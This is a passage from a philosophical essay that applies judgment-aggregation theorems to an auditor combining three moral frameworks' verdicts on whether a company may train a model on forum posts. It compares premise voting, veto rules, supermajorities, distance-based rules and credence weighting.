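The second condition is easier to meet. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but removing any member makes it consistent. An agenda is even-number-negatable if it contains such a set and negating some even number of the set's members also makes the set consistent. In the forum case, P, Q and not-R form such a set, since negating P and Q makes it consistent. List notes that the only agendas without this property are those whose propositions use no logical connectives except "not" and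 "if and only if", and those with the same structure.

### An agenda that escapes and one that does not

The Dokow–Holzman theorem does not apply to the forum agenda when the company's standard is fixed in advance, because the agenda is then even-number-negatable but not path-connected. A chain of implications can lead from accepting one proposition to rejecting another, since P together with not-R implies not-Q. But a chain that starts from rejecting P, Q or R leads only to further rejections.

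Some rule other than dictatorship must therefore satisfy independence and the unanimity condition, and Mongin gives one for the equivalent court agenda. The group accepts P, Q or R if every judge accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The result is always consistent, because everyone accepts R exactly when everyone accepts both P and Q. The rule is also anonymous, but it breaks systematicity because P needs the support of all three judges while not-P needs only one.

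Applied to the forum case, this rule gives "no, no, no". Every framework has a veto over every favourable answer, and the plan fails on permission because of the deontological judge and on harm because of the consequentialist. On this agenda, it is the only anonymous rule that satisfies independence and the unanimity condition. To see why a less severe rule fails, suppose two of the three judges were enough to accept P. If everyone accepts Q and two judges accept P, the group must accept R, which has the same two supporters, so two are enough for R. If everyone accepts P and two judges accept Q and R, the group accepts R and therefore Q, so two are enough for Q. But then the group must accept R in the original forum table, where R has only one supporter, so one is enough for R. The same reasoning shows that one is also enough for P and for Q. Then, if one judge accepts only P, another accepts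 only Q and the third accepts neither, the group has to accept R although nobody does, which breaks the unanimity condition.

Now suppose that the judges also vote on the standard itself, S, under which R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. This is a natural question because moral theories disagree about how such considerations combine. Adding S makes the agenda path-connected. If P and S are both false, R must be true, so a chain can now lead from a rejection to an acceptance. By the Dokow–Holzman theorem, only dictatorships satisfy the conditions.

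The veto rule can give contradictory judgments, as it does in this case. The deontological and consequentialist judges answer as before and accept S. The virtue judge still accepts P and Q, but now thinks the practice is unacceptable because the company pays the authors nothing, so she rejects R and S. Nobody accepts R, and at least one judge rejects each of the other three propositions, so the group rejects all four. It thus concludes that permission is inadequate, that the practice is unacceptable and that S is false. But under S, inadequate permission makes the practice unacceptable, so S cannot be false if the first two conclusions are true.

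This argument treats the standard as an ordinary "if and only if" statement about the case. Mongin raises the possibility that a legal doctrine is more like a command or rule than a proposition, and one could say the same of a company's ethical standard. A judge who rejects such a rule may mean only that it is a bad guide to other cases. Whether the larger agenda is the right model therefore depends on what the auditor means when she asks the judges about S.

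List sketches why path-connected agendas lead to dictatorship. A group of judges is "winning" for a proposition if the rule accepts the proposition whenever they, and only they, support it. If one proposition leads to another by a single step of implication, every group that wins for the first also wins for the second. Since the agenda is path-connected, the same groups then win for every proposition. The other conditions imply that adding members to a winning group leaves it winning, and that the judges common to any two winning groups also form a winning group. There must therefore be a smallest winning group that is part of all the others. If it had more than one member, its members could disagree about P, and neither the supporters of P nor its opponents would include the whole group. The rule would then accept neither P nor not-P, which collective rationality forbids. So the smallest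 winning group has just one member, who is the dictator.

This argument fails on the original forum agenda at the step meant to show that all propositions share the same winning groups. No chain leads from not-P to P, so one judge can be enough to reject P even when all three are needed to accept it.

### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The best-known impossibility theorem about collective decisions is older and concerns rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He required a rule to work for all possible individual rankings and to respect unanimous preferences. He also required the collective ranking of any two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two, which he called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that any rule meeting these conditions is a dictatorship.

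One can restate his problem in terms of judgments by treating a ranking as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose the auditor asks the three judges to rank three plans, A, B and C, and each judge gives a different order:

| Judge's ranking | A is better than B | B is better than C | A is better than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | No |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | No |
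| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it has no best plan. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the French mathematician described in the eighteenth century. The pattern of answers is the same as in the contract case, but here transitivity connects the three questions, whereas in court the law does. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

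One can derive Arrow's theorem by using an agenda of all statements of the form "x is better than y", where a set of statements is consistent only if some ranking fits it. This agenda is path-connected, and one can even get from a statement to its opposite. Each step may use its own assumption, even if the assumptions conflict. For example, if A is better than B, then assuming that B is better than C implies that A is better than C. From there, assuming that B is better than A implies that B is better than C. From that, assuming that C is better than A implies that B is better than A. The agenda is also even-number-negatable. The statements that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A are jointly inconsistent, but reversing the first two gives the ranking C, B, A.

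The Dokow–Holzman theorem therefore applies. Universal domain and non-dictatorship carry over directly, independence becomes Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the unanimity condition becomes the Pareto principle, under which the group prefers A to B if everyone does. The result is Arrow's theorem for strict rankings, in which nobody is indifferent between two options. Dietrich and List published this derivation in 2007. According to Mongin, Dokow and Holzman later recovered the full theorem, which allows indifference, through a longer derivation.

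The 2002 theorem is too weak for this purpose. In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) showed that a similar theorem holds for rankings. It assumes anonymity and a stronger form of independence than Arrow did, but it does not need the Pareto principle.

Converting judgments into rankings is harder than the reverse. One could treat each possible pair of answers on P and Q as an option, but a judge's answers only show which pair she would rank first, and the outcome of a vote between pairs also depends on the rest of her ranking. If the consequentialist and the virtue judge both ranked the deontological judge's pair ("no" on permission and "yes" on harm) second, that pair would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. There would be no Condorcet paradox, even though majority voting on P, Q and R still gives an inconsistent result.

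In the same paper, List and Pettit draw on work by the mathematician Donald Saari to trace both paradoxes to a common source. A rule that satisfies independence and anonymity can use only the number of judges for and against each proposition. In the forum case, the judges vote 2–1 for P, 2–1 for Q and 2–1 against R. Three judges who each violate the company's standard could produce the same totals if two accepted P and Q but rejected R, and the third rejected P and Q but accepted R. It would be unsurprising if their combined verdict violated the standard too. But the rule must give the same verdict for the three consistent judges, because their totals are the same.

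One can read this as an explanation of why reasonable conditions conflict or, as Saari does for rankings, as a reason to give up independence. Saari's reading seems better for the forum company's auditor, who has the whole table and can see that each judge is consistent. She has little reason to use a rule that ignores their consistency.

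## What ways out of the theorem are there?

No rule meets all of List and Pettit's conditions, so an auditor who wants a usable rule has to give one of them up. Depending on how she does this, she will approve the forum company's plan, reject it, or get no answer.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The most familiar way out is what List and Pettit call the priority strategy. The judges vote only on the propositions that have priority, and the auditor deduces the rest. If the premises have priority, as when a court votes on the issues, P and Q pass and R follows. The auditor then approves the plan, although two of the three judges consider it unacceptable. This premise-based rule never produces a contradiction, but it breaks systematicity, because the judges' views on P and Q count while their views on R do not.

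If the judges vote only on R, the plan fails by two to one. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) points out that this conclusion-based rule also breaks systematicity. The rule gives the company little guidance when R fails, because the auditor can infer only that at least one premise is false. If R had passed, both P and Q would have followed.

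The two rules disagree only in the six profiles where majority voting is inconsistent. In all six, the premise-based rule approves the plan and the conclusion-based rule rejects it. The opposite can't happen, because any majority for R is also a majority for P and for Q. So under a standard like the company's, the premise-based rule is more lenient whenever the two disagree.

One way to choose between the rules is by how often each is right. Grossi and Pigozzi (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation: A Primer*, report that Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz found premise voting more reliable, as did List separately. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the two rules, and a third that lies between them, for committees of different sizes and levels of competence. A small calculation shows how much the choice matters for three judges. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each premise,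 independently of everything else.

| True state of the plan | Premise voting approves | Conclusion voting approves |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% |
| One premise true | 17% | 11% |
| Neither premise true | 5% | 2% |

Premise voting approves more good plans than conclusion voting, but also more bad ones. With three judges, the choice between them depends on whether wrongly approving a plan is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Premise voting has a clear advantage only in larger groups, where the majority on each premise is almost certain to be right. Conclusion voting gets worse at recognising good plans as the group grows, because each judge has only a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of accepting one.

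The calculation also assumes that the judges make independent mistakes about a question that has a right answer. The deontological judge probably does not fit this description. She accepts only explicit permission, so she would give the same answer about every opt-out plan.

Premise voting can also be manipulated. The consequentialist judge sincerely accepts P and rejects R. If she pretends to reject P, then P fails by two to one and R fails with it, as she wanted. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) proves that any rule that accepts all consistent profiles and that nobody can manipulate in this way must satisfy independence. An imaginary judge has no motive to lie, but the person who fills in her answers may care whether the company gets its approval.

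### Which propositions are the premises?

List and Pettit had a more basic doubt about premise voting. They thought that there is no independent standard for which propositions count as premises, and that people with different background assumptions would choose different premises: "One individual's conclusion may be another's premise."

This doubt may not seem to apply to the forum case, because the company has named its premises. There is some logical support for its choice. Premises have to be logically independent, or voting on them could itself produce a contradiction, and P and Q are the only independent pair. P and R, for example, are not independent, since nobody can consistently accept R and reject P.

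But the standard requires only that R hold exactly when P and Q both hold, so one can reason in either direction. Someone who is surer that the plan is unacceptable than that its notice and opt-out are adequate can start by rejecting R and conclude that one of the premises is false. The frameworks also disagree about which propositions are premises and which are conclusions. The consequentialist judges permission by its effects, so for her P is already a conclusion.

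The auditor could instead let the judges vote on all three propositions in a fixed order. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind, which it credits to Peleg and Zamir. The majority decides each proposition in turn, unless earlier decisions have already settled it. In the forum case, everything depends on the order:

| Order of voting | P | Q | R | Whose position wins |
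|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R or Q, P, R | Yes | Yes | Yes | Virtue |
| P, R, Q or R, P, Q | Yes | No | No | Consequentialist |
| Q, R, P or R, Q, P | No | Yes | No | Deontological |

Each framework wins in two of the six orders, so whoever sets the order chooses the winner. Dietrich and List think premise voting works best where some quantities clearly depend on others, as a country's output depends on the number of workers and their productivity. They see no such clear division in complex systems like the economy or the climate. The forum case is somewhere in between. The company can justify treating P and Q as premises by pointing to its published standard, but this relies on the company's authority to set the standard, and someone whose framework leads them to reject the standard has no reason to accept the justification.

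### Giving some frameworks more power

An auditor who lets one framework decide everything gives up only anonymity. The virtue judge would approve the plan, and either of the others would reject it. List and Pettit describe a much milder arrangement in which the authority steps in only when the group's votes conflict, and members can appeal. For three frameworks, the authority would decide only the six profiles in which majority voting fails, but the forum case is one of them.

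The auditor could also use an oligarchy, a rule that accepts a proposition only if every framework in a chosen group accepts it. *Classification aggregation* (2026) restates the doctrinal paradox as a theorem that, for this agenda, oligarchies are the only rules that decide each proposition separately, respect unanimity and never produce contradictory judgments. Oligarchies include dictatorships, where the group has one member, and the rule that gives all three frameworks a veto.

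Every oligarchy except the virtue judge's dictatorship rejects the forum plan, but the oligarchies of two reject it for different reasons. The oligarchy of the deontological and virtue judges rejects it on permission alone, that of the consequentialist and virtue judges rejects it on harm alone, and that of the consequentialist and deontological judges rejects it on both.

Allowing occasional contradictions would not give the auditor many more options. The same paper cites approximate versions of the theorem, by Nehama and by Filmus and colleagues. Roughly, they show that if a rule of this kind is almost always consistent, it must closely resemble one that is always consistent.

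### Asking for more than a majority

Another way out is to treat all judges and propositions equally but accept only propositions that a supermajority of judges supports. List proved that the results are always consistent if acceptance requires more than (k − 1)/k of the judges, where k is the number of issues and a proposition and its negation count as one issue.

Suppose the group accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of the judges accept it. Then fewer than 1/k of the judges reject each accepted proposition. The group can accept at most k propositions, one for each issue, so even if different judges reject each one, some judge rejects none of them. Since that judge's views are consistent and include every proposition the group accepts, the group's views are consistent too.

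The forum case has three issues, so a proposition needs the support of more than two thirds of the judges. With three frameworks as judges, that means all of them, while a panel of nine would need seven votes. No proposition or negation has unanimous support, so the group accepts nothing. The auditor has given up completeness, the part of collective rationality that requires an answer to every question.

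List and Pettit think a group that needed this much agreement would rarely get anything done. The company still has to decide whether to start training, even if an auditor might think it better to admit disagreement than to hide it. If the company treats the lack of an answer as a refusal, each framework has a veto again, and the auditor has favoured negative answers over positive ones after all.

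She could also report the majority's contradictory answers unchanged. List and Pettit consider this unattractive because such answers can hardly guide action. Grossi and Pigozzi mention a more recent proposal on which such a set is acceptable as long as no alternative is sure to contain fewer mistakes. The majority's answers pass this test. They are wrong only about R if the virtue judge is right about everything, only about Q if the consequentialist is, and only about P if the deontological judge is. The set is therefore a reasonable collection of guesses, but not a verdict supported by reasons.

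### When the judges line up

Majority voting works well for most profiles, so the auditor could keep it and give up universal domain. She would then need to know which profiles it works for. List identified a large class of them, which he called unidimensionally aligned. A profile is unidimensionally aligned if one can arrange the judges from left to right so that, for each proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it.

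If the number of judges is odd, the judge in the middle then belongs to the majority on every proposition. The majority's judgments are the same as hers, so they are consistent if hers are. The judges can still disagree about every proposition, including the verdict. They might, for example, range from most liberal to most conservative, with a different cut-off point on that scale for each proposition.

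The three frameworks cannot line up in this way, because all three judges would have to stand at an end and a line has only two. The deontological judge is alone in rejecting P, so in the middle she would have supporters of P on both sides. The consequentialist cannot stand in the middle for the same reason, since she is alone in rejecting Q, and neither can the virtue judge, who is alone in accepting R.

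No single scale fits the judges. Ranking them by strictness fails because the deontological judge is strict about permission and lenient about harm, while the consequentialist is the reverse. A weaker condition by Dietrich and List, called value-restriction, also fails. It requires every minimally inconsistent set of propositions to contain two that no judge accepts together. Here the set is P, Q and not-R, and exactly one judge accepts each pair: the virtue judge accepts P and Q, the consequentialist P and not-R, and the deontological judge Q and not-R.

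A small change in one judge's views would be enough to line them up. If the company produced good evidence that its model does not memorise personal stories or displace the forum's authors, the consequentialist would accept Q and therefore R, and the majority would consistently approve the plan. If instead the virtue judge began to suspect the company's motives and rejected P, she would agree with the deontological judge on everything, and the majority would consistently reject the plan.

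List and Pettit suggest that discussion could bring a group's views closer together in this way. Discussion could help the judges agree about facts such as memorisation, but it would not remove the deontological judge's objection to treating silence as permission. If the views don't change, the auditor has no result to report, because the rule covers only aligned profiles.

### Choosing the closest consistent position

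Distance-based rules start from the whole table. The auditor considers every consistent set of answers, counts how many individual answers it would overrule, and chooses the set with the lowest total. The number of answers on which two sets differ is their Hamming distance. In the forum case, four sets are consistent:

| Possible result (P, Q, R) | Distance from deontological judge | Distance from consequentialist | Distance from virtue judge | Total |
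|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The majority's answers (yes, yes, no) would score only 3, but they are inconsistent, so they are ruled out. Each judge's own position scores 4 and rejecting everything scores 5, so the three judges' positions tie. The auditor needs another principle to break the tie. Choosing a favourite framework would violate anonymity. She could adopt a cautious principle, such as rejecting any plan that does not clearly win, but two of the tied positions reject the plan, one because of permission and the other because of harm. She would still have to choose between those reasons.

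Other ways of measuring disagreement can break the tie. Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one set of judgments into the other. For example, the virtue judge and the consequentialist differ on R only because they differ on Q, so the distance between them should be 1. With this measure, the virtue judge's position scores 2, the other two judges' positions score 3 each, and rejecting everything scores 4, so the plan passes.

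This correction brings back the question of which propositions are premises, because it in effect ignores R and counts only disagreements about P and Q. Disagreements about R can instead be given a weight w, with those about P and Q still counting as 1. Approving the plan then scores 2 + 2w, and the deontological and consequentialist positions each score 3 + w. The auditor approves the plan if w is less than 1 and rejects it if w is more than 1. The three positions tie only when w equals 1, as in the ordinary Hamming distance, which gives the verdict the same weight as each reason.

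Distance-based rules satisfy universal domain and, if the tie-break is fair, anonymity. They give up independence, because an answer about harm can affect the result on permission. They are also hard to compute for long questionnaires. With thirty logically independent premises, for example, a brute-force search would have to compare more than a billion consistent sets of answers.

### How recent work assesses these rules

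Gabriella Pigozzi, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry in June 2025, presents independence as useful mainly because it protects a rule from manipulation. She notes that critics consider it unsuitable for logically connected propositions. She is less positive about giving up completeness, because rules that keep independence and unanimity then become weak oligarchies, in which the group must accept whatever certain members all accept. The entry also covers the newer problem of how a group should respond to new information. Ideally, the result would be the same whether the judges revised their views before the auditor combined them or the auditor revised the combined view afterwards. In 2024 Dietrich and List proved another impossibility theorem about this requirement.

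Dietrich and List take a similar view of independence in their 2026 paper. They consider universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity hard to give up, but ask why the group's judgment on one question should ignore what its members think about related ones. They think the median performs reasonably well overall among the rules they examine. For yes-or-no questions the median is the majority, so it fails in the forum case. It becomes reliably consistent only with a very large number of competent and independent judges, and an auditor cannot find thousands of independent moral frameworks. As remedies, they suggest restricting the profiles or voting on premises.

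*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) is about vague language, but it is unusually relevant here because its judges are perspectives instead of people. It finds two main possibilities for a rule that works for every profile, decides each sentence separately, respects unanimity and gives every perspective some influence, and neither would help the company decide. The first counts a sentence as true overall only if it is true from every perspective, so none of the forum propositions would be true, and neither would their negations. The second counts a sentence as true overall if it is true from at least one perspective, so P, Q, R and all their negations would be true.

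Premise voting is probably the easiest of these rules for the forum company to defend, because it gives a complete answer with reasons and the company stated its premises in advance. But it approves a plan that two of the three frameworks reject, so the auditor should at least report that along with the approval. The table lists each rule's drawbacks.

| Route | Condition it gives up | Result in the forum case |
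|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Systematicity | Yes to P, Q and R |
| Vote on the conclusion | Systematicity; completeness when R fails | No to R, no answer on P or Q |
| Vote in a fixed order | Systematicity | Any one judge's position, depending on the order |
| Let one framework decide | Anonymity | Approval by the virtue judge, rejection by either of the others |
| Let two frameworks decide jointly | Anonymity and systematicity | No to R, for reasons that depend on the pair |
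| Give every framework a veto | Systematicity | No to P, Q and R |
| Require more than two thirds | Completeness | No answer on anything |
| Use majority voting only for aligned profiles | Universal domain | No result, because the judges do not line up |
| Choose the closest consistent set | Systematicity, including independence | Three-way tie between the judges' positions |
| Report the majority's answers unchanged | Consistency | Yes to P and Q, no to R |

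## Does the theorem apply to moral theories as well as to people?

List and Pettit proved their theorem for groups of people. The forum case applies it to moral theories by giving each one an imaginary judge, but theories may not be enough like people for this to work. Philosophers have already used results about aggregation to argue that some organisations deserve blame in their own right, and to ask what the moral facts are if even ideal advisers disagree about them.

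### Who is to blame for a group's judgment?

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit argued that any group that avows purposes will face the discursive dilemma and has to resolve it by being rational as a group, which can mean accepting something that most of its members reject. He concluded that such groups are subjects with minds of their own, and he and List developed the idea in *Group Agency* (2011).

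*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives a later version of the argument. An agent is anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them. Social scientists routinely explain what companies and states do by treating them as agents, and List thinks this gives us some reason to believe they are. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it can also make moral judgments and be guided by them, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. List sees no reason why a well-organised company could not meet these conditions.

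List argues that blame for a group's decision can't always fall on its members, even though the group does nothing without them. His example is a version of the contract case with three questions instead of two, in which each judge answers no to a different one. All three judges therefore think the defendant is not liable, but a court that votes on each question finds her liable. If members are to blame only for decisions they supported, no judge is to blame for this one, so List holds the court itself responsible. He admits that the absence of a blameworthy member does not prove his view, since some harms are nobody's fault. The argument also needs the claim that the group meets the conditions for responsibility.

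Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, denies that there is a gap to fill. His example is a university committee that gives tenure to a Ms Borderline by voting separately on her research, teaching and service, although every member thinks she fails one of the three requirements. A rival, Ms Secondbest, complains that nobody on the committee wanted this result. But if the committee had voted directly on tenure, Ms Borderline could have complained that a majority thought she met each requirement. List and Pettit's theorem implies that every procedure is open to such complaints, so Szigeti concludes that nobody did wrong by adopting this one. If somebody acted culpably in such a case, we can blame that person. If nobody did, the loser may still deserve some redress, but there is no blame left to assign to the committee.

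Szigeti's objection is convincing for committees that follow a reasonable procedure in good faith. It less clearly covers List's other main example, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Szigeti limits his argument to problems with how a group combines its members' opinions, and the problem here was how the company ran its ships.

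The same thing could happen in the forum case if the company added a third premise, that the authors receive a fair return. Suppose the deontological judge rejects only permission, the consequentialist rejects only harm, and the virtue judge rejects only the return. Premise voting would then approve a plan that all three consider unacceptable. The argument for group responsibility does not apply here, because the three theories do not form an organisation that could have beliefs or control its choices. Only the auditor who chose the procedure and the managers who relied on it can answer for the approval. The auditor could borrow Szigeti's defence that every procedure has some flaw of this kind, but it would not excuse her for not mentioning that all three judges had rejected the plan.

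### Advisers who still disagree

Adler, a legal scholar, comes closer to the auditor's problem in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016). He starts from a family of views in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. On these views, the moral facts depend on what a community of idealised advisers would prefer. The advisers are typically well informed, rational and impartial. Adler uses Arrow's methods to investigate whether such advisers could still rank the same options differently and, if so, which option is morally better.

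In Arrow's terms, the advisers are the voters, and the collective ranking is the truth about which options are better. His conditions then become claims about morality. The Pareto principle means that an option is better if every adviser prefers it, which anyone who holds such a view should accept. Non-dictatorship means that no single adviser's preferences settle every moral question. Independence means that whether plan A is better than plan B depends only on how the advisers compare A with B. Arrow's theorem shows that these claims cannot all be true if the advisers may hold any rankings and the moral facts must form a complete ranking.

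Suppose three advisers rank plans A, B and C as the judges did in Condorcet's paradox. If the majority's preferences were the moral facts, each plan would be worse than one of the others. We could avoid this by saying that one option is better than another only when all the advisers agree, but these three don't agree about any pair, so no plan would be better than any other. Giving up independence would restore a ranking, but then an adviser who changed her mind about C might change whether A is better than B. That is an odd thing to believe about morality, even if an auditor might accept it in a scoring method.

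On the views Adler examines, the advisers differ from the forum company's judges because nothing beyond the advisers' preferences could show that one of them was mistaken. The auditor, however, may think that one of the three frameworks is true and the others false, without knowing which. She therefore needs her own reasons for accepting the theorem's conditions.

### Theories do not share a standard

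Judges in a court apply the same law, which is the most obvious difference between a court and the frameworks. So far the three judges have all applied the company's standard, under which the practice is acceptable (R) exactly when permission is adequate (P) and harm is contained (Q). Many deontologists and consequentialists would not reason this way if they weren't given this standard.

In a 2008 article in *Economics & Philosophy*, the political scientist Michael Miller proved that the discursive dilemma persists when people reason in different ways. In his model, only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee that a group's decision is consistent with its supporting reasons, and only for a small class of reasoning methods.

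The forum case shows how this can happen. Suppose the deontologist looks only at permission and the consequentialist only at harm, while the virtue judge still requires both:

| Judge | Accepts R exactly when she accepts | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | P | No | Yes | No |
| Consequentialist | Q | Yes | No | No |
| Virtue | P and Q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | | Yes | Yes | No |

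The answers are the same as before. The majority's answers violate all three judges' standards, which meets the objection that the majority no longer contradicts itself because there is no common standard to violate. A deontologist who accepted P, a consequentialist who accepted Q, and a virtue ethicist who accepted both would each have to accept R. The company would be told that it had met every framework's requirements and still failed.

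This reply depends on the judges agreeing that P and Q together are enough for R. If the virtue judge also wanted the authors to be paid, she could consistently accept P and Q and reject R. The majority's answers would then fit her standard, though the auditor would still have to explain why the audit was following that standard.

Different standards can also produce a new paradox. Suppose a publisher's authors have all signed a broad release, and the publisher intends to replace some of them with the model it trains. The deontologist accepts P because the authors explicitly gave permission, and rejects Q because the publisher intends the harm. The consequentialist rejects P because the authors signed the release without reading it, so it doesn't protect those who would have objected. She accepts Q because she expects the losses to be small. The virtue judge rejects both.

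| Judge | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consequentialist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Virtue | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The majority now approves a practice with inadequate permission and uncontained harm, which none of the three standards allows. This could never happen under the company's standard. Each judge still has four possible sets of answers, so there are again 64 profiles. Majority voting violates all three standards in four of them, three like the forum case and one like the publisher's. It failed in six profiles under the shared standard.

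The three standards agree that a practice is acceptable if it passes on both P and Q, and unacceptable if it fails on both. Suppose the auditor requires only that the combined answers respect these two commitments. This excludes two of the eight possible sets of answers, "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes". The same two are impossible when somebody ranks three plans and answers whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether A is better than C, so the two problems have the same structure. If the judges may give any of the six remaining sets of answers, Arrow's theorem applies, and the only rules that decide each question separately and respect unanimity are dictatorships.

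Even the veto rule can be inconsistent here, although it was always consistent under the company's standard. Suppose the deontologist accepts only P, the consequentialist accepts only Q, and the virtue judge accepts both. All three accept R for different reasons, but neither P nor Q has unanimous support, so the group approves the practice while rejecting both premises.

Arrow's theorem no longer applies directly if each judge has to stick to her own standard, because each then has only four possible sets of answers instead of six. This makes some other rules possible. For example, the deontologist could decide P and R while the majority decides Q. The result is always consistent, because she always gives P and R the same answer, but she has complete control of the verdict. A rule that decides each question separately and respects unanimity still can't treat the frameworks equally. An equal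 rule of this kind only has to specify whether each proposition is accepted when it has one supporter and when it has two. There are 64 such rules, and each breaks one of the shared commitments in some profile.

### The theories stay fixed while the practices change

Universal domain requires a rule to work for every combination of consistent judgments. This makes sense for people, because members join and leave a group and change their minds. Theories don't change in these ways, so a rule for combining three of them may not need to handle judgments that none of them implies. The economist Ian Little made a similar objection to Arrow's theorem in 1952, arguing that one should take people's tastes as given.

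Even if the theories stay the same, the practices they judge vary. An auditor who evaluates a forum company and then a record label will get two different profiles from the same three frameworks. If she has committed to one rule for both cases, it has to handle both profiles. She could avoid this by deciding each case on its own merits, so that two frameworks' objection to permission might be decisive for medical records but not for recipes. A score can vary in this way only if its formula takes the difference into account.

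The rule still doesn't have to handle every conceivable profile for the impossibility to apply, and how many it must handle depends on the theorem. For the 2002 theorem with three judges, the forum case alone is enough, because all 16 anonymous and systematic rules fail on it.

Giving up systematicity and keeping only independence helps only a little more. Suppose the auditor knows that the frameworks' order of strictness on each question is fixed. The deontologist is always the hardest to satisfy about permission, the consequentialist the easiest, and the virtue judge in between. For harm, the order is reversed. This strong assumption reduces the 64 profiles under the company's standard to 16. Majority voting still fails in one of them, the forum case.

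The veto rule is the only one that satisfies anonymity, independence and the unanimity condition and always respects the company's standard, even on these 16 profiles. The earlier argument still works because, besides the forum case, it needs only some kinds of practice for which all the judges accept one of the premises, and one for which only the consequentialist accepts P and only the deontologist accepts Q.

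A regulator with hundreds of such practices to review should expect to meet cases like these. Novelists might individually license their books for a model that will put translators out of work. All three judges could accept the permission while the consequentialist objects to the harm. A developer might build a spelling checker from an abandoned wiki after posting a notice there, which harms nobody but would not satisfy the deontologist. A chatbot company might train on customers' conversations unless they find a well-hidden opt-out setting. The consequentialist could accept the permission but worry about privacy, the deontologist could reject the permission but accept the company's precautions, and the virtue judge could object to both.

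### Credences in place of votes

Nobody has to give the three theories equal votes. Someone who is unsure which framework is true can weight each one by her credence, the degree of belief she gives it, and the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a voting method for moral uncertainty that uses credences as weights. Suppose the auditor's credences are 0.35 for the deontological framework, 0.40 for the consequentialist one and 0.25 for virtue ethics. In the forum case, the frameworks that accept each proposition have these total weights:

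- P: 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65
- Q: 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60
- R: 0.25

P and Q each have more than half the weight, and R has much less, so a weighted majority gives the same contradictory answers as before. As long as every credence is below one half, any two frameworks outweigh the third, so weighted voting always gives the same result as simple majority voting and fails in the same six profiles under the company's standard. Using the survey of philosophers that *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* cites would not change this, because none of its three shares exceeds 37%. If one framework has more than half the weight, the contradictions disappear, but only because that framework decides everything.

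Weights do make a difference to some of the other rules:

| Rule, with the weights above | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each proposition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on the premises only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than two thirds of the weight | No answer | No answer | No |
| Closest consistent set | Yes | No | No |

The two-thirds rule gave no answer when the judges had equal votes. Now it rejects the plan, because the frameworks that reject R have a combined weight of 0.75, but it still gives no reason. The closest-set rule had ended in a three-way tie. With each disagreement multiplied by the judge's weight, the consequentialist position scores 1.2, the deontological position scores 1.3, and approving the plan and rejecting everything each score 1.5. Any two judges differ on exactly two answers, so each judge's position scores twice the combined weight of the other two.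 The consequentialist therefore has the lowest score and wins because her framework has the largest weight. If the auditor's credences changed slightly, from 0.35 and 0.40 to 0.38 and 0.37, the plan would still be rejected, but the reason would change from harm to permission.

The three totals are compatible as degrees of belief. Someone can be 65% confident that permission is adequate, 60% confident that harm is contained and only 25% confident that both are true. The totals contradict each other once the auditor turns each one into a yes or no.

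### How many theories are there?

Counting people is easy, but there is no obvious way to count moral theories. Deontologists disagree about whether property or consent matters more, and consequentialists about whether to judge acts or rules, so an auditor could list each of these views separately. If each theory on her list gets one vote, how she divides the theories affects the result. The table below shows the result for the forum plan if she splits one framework into three versions that all give the same answers and leaves the other two whole.

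| Framework divided into three | Votes on P | Votes on Q | Votes on R | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 | Contradictory |
| Deontological | 2–3 | 4–1 | 1–4 | Rejected because of permission |
| Consequentialist | 4–1 | 2–3 | 1–4 | Rejected because of harm |
| Virtue | 4–1 | 4–1 | 3–2 | Approved |

Whoever draws up the list can therefore choose the outcome without changing anybody's moral views. Grouping theories by their verdicts would not solve this problem. Rule consequentialists often agree with deontologists about scraping and piracy, but because of the effects of general rules, so one could reasonably put them in either group.

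Credences reduce this problem, because someone who divides a theory can divide its credence as well. If the deontological framework's 0.35 becomes 0.20 for a consent-based version and 0.15 for a property-based one, and both give the same answers, all the totals stay the same. If the versions disagree, the totals change, as they should. But if the auditor lists five theories and gives each a credence of one fifth because she has no better idea, the outcome again depends on how she drew up the list.

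A more basic reply is that theories have no claim to equal treatment. A town that gives some residents two votes and others one wrongs the people with one, but an auditor who ignores virtue ethics does not wrong the theory. Anonymity is a fairness condition, so the auditor can give it up without regret if there is nobody to be unfair to.

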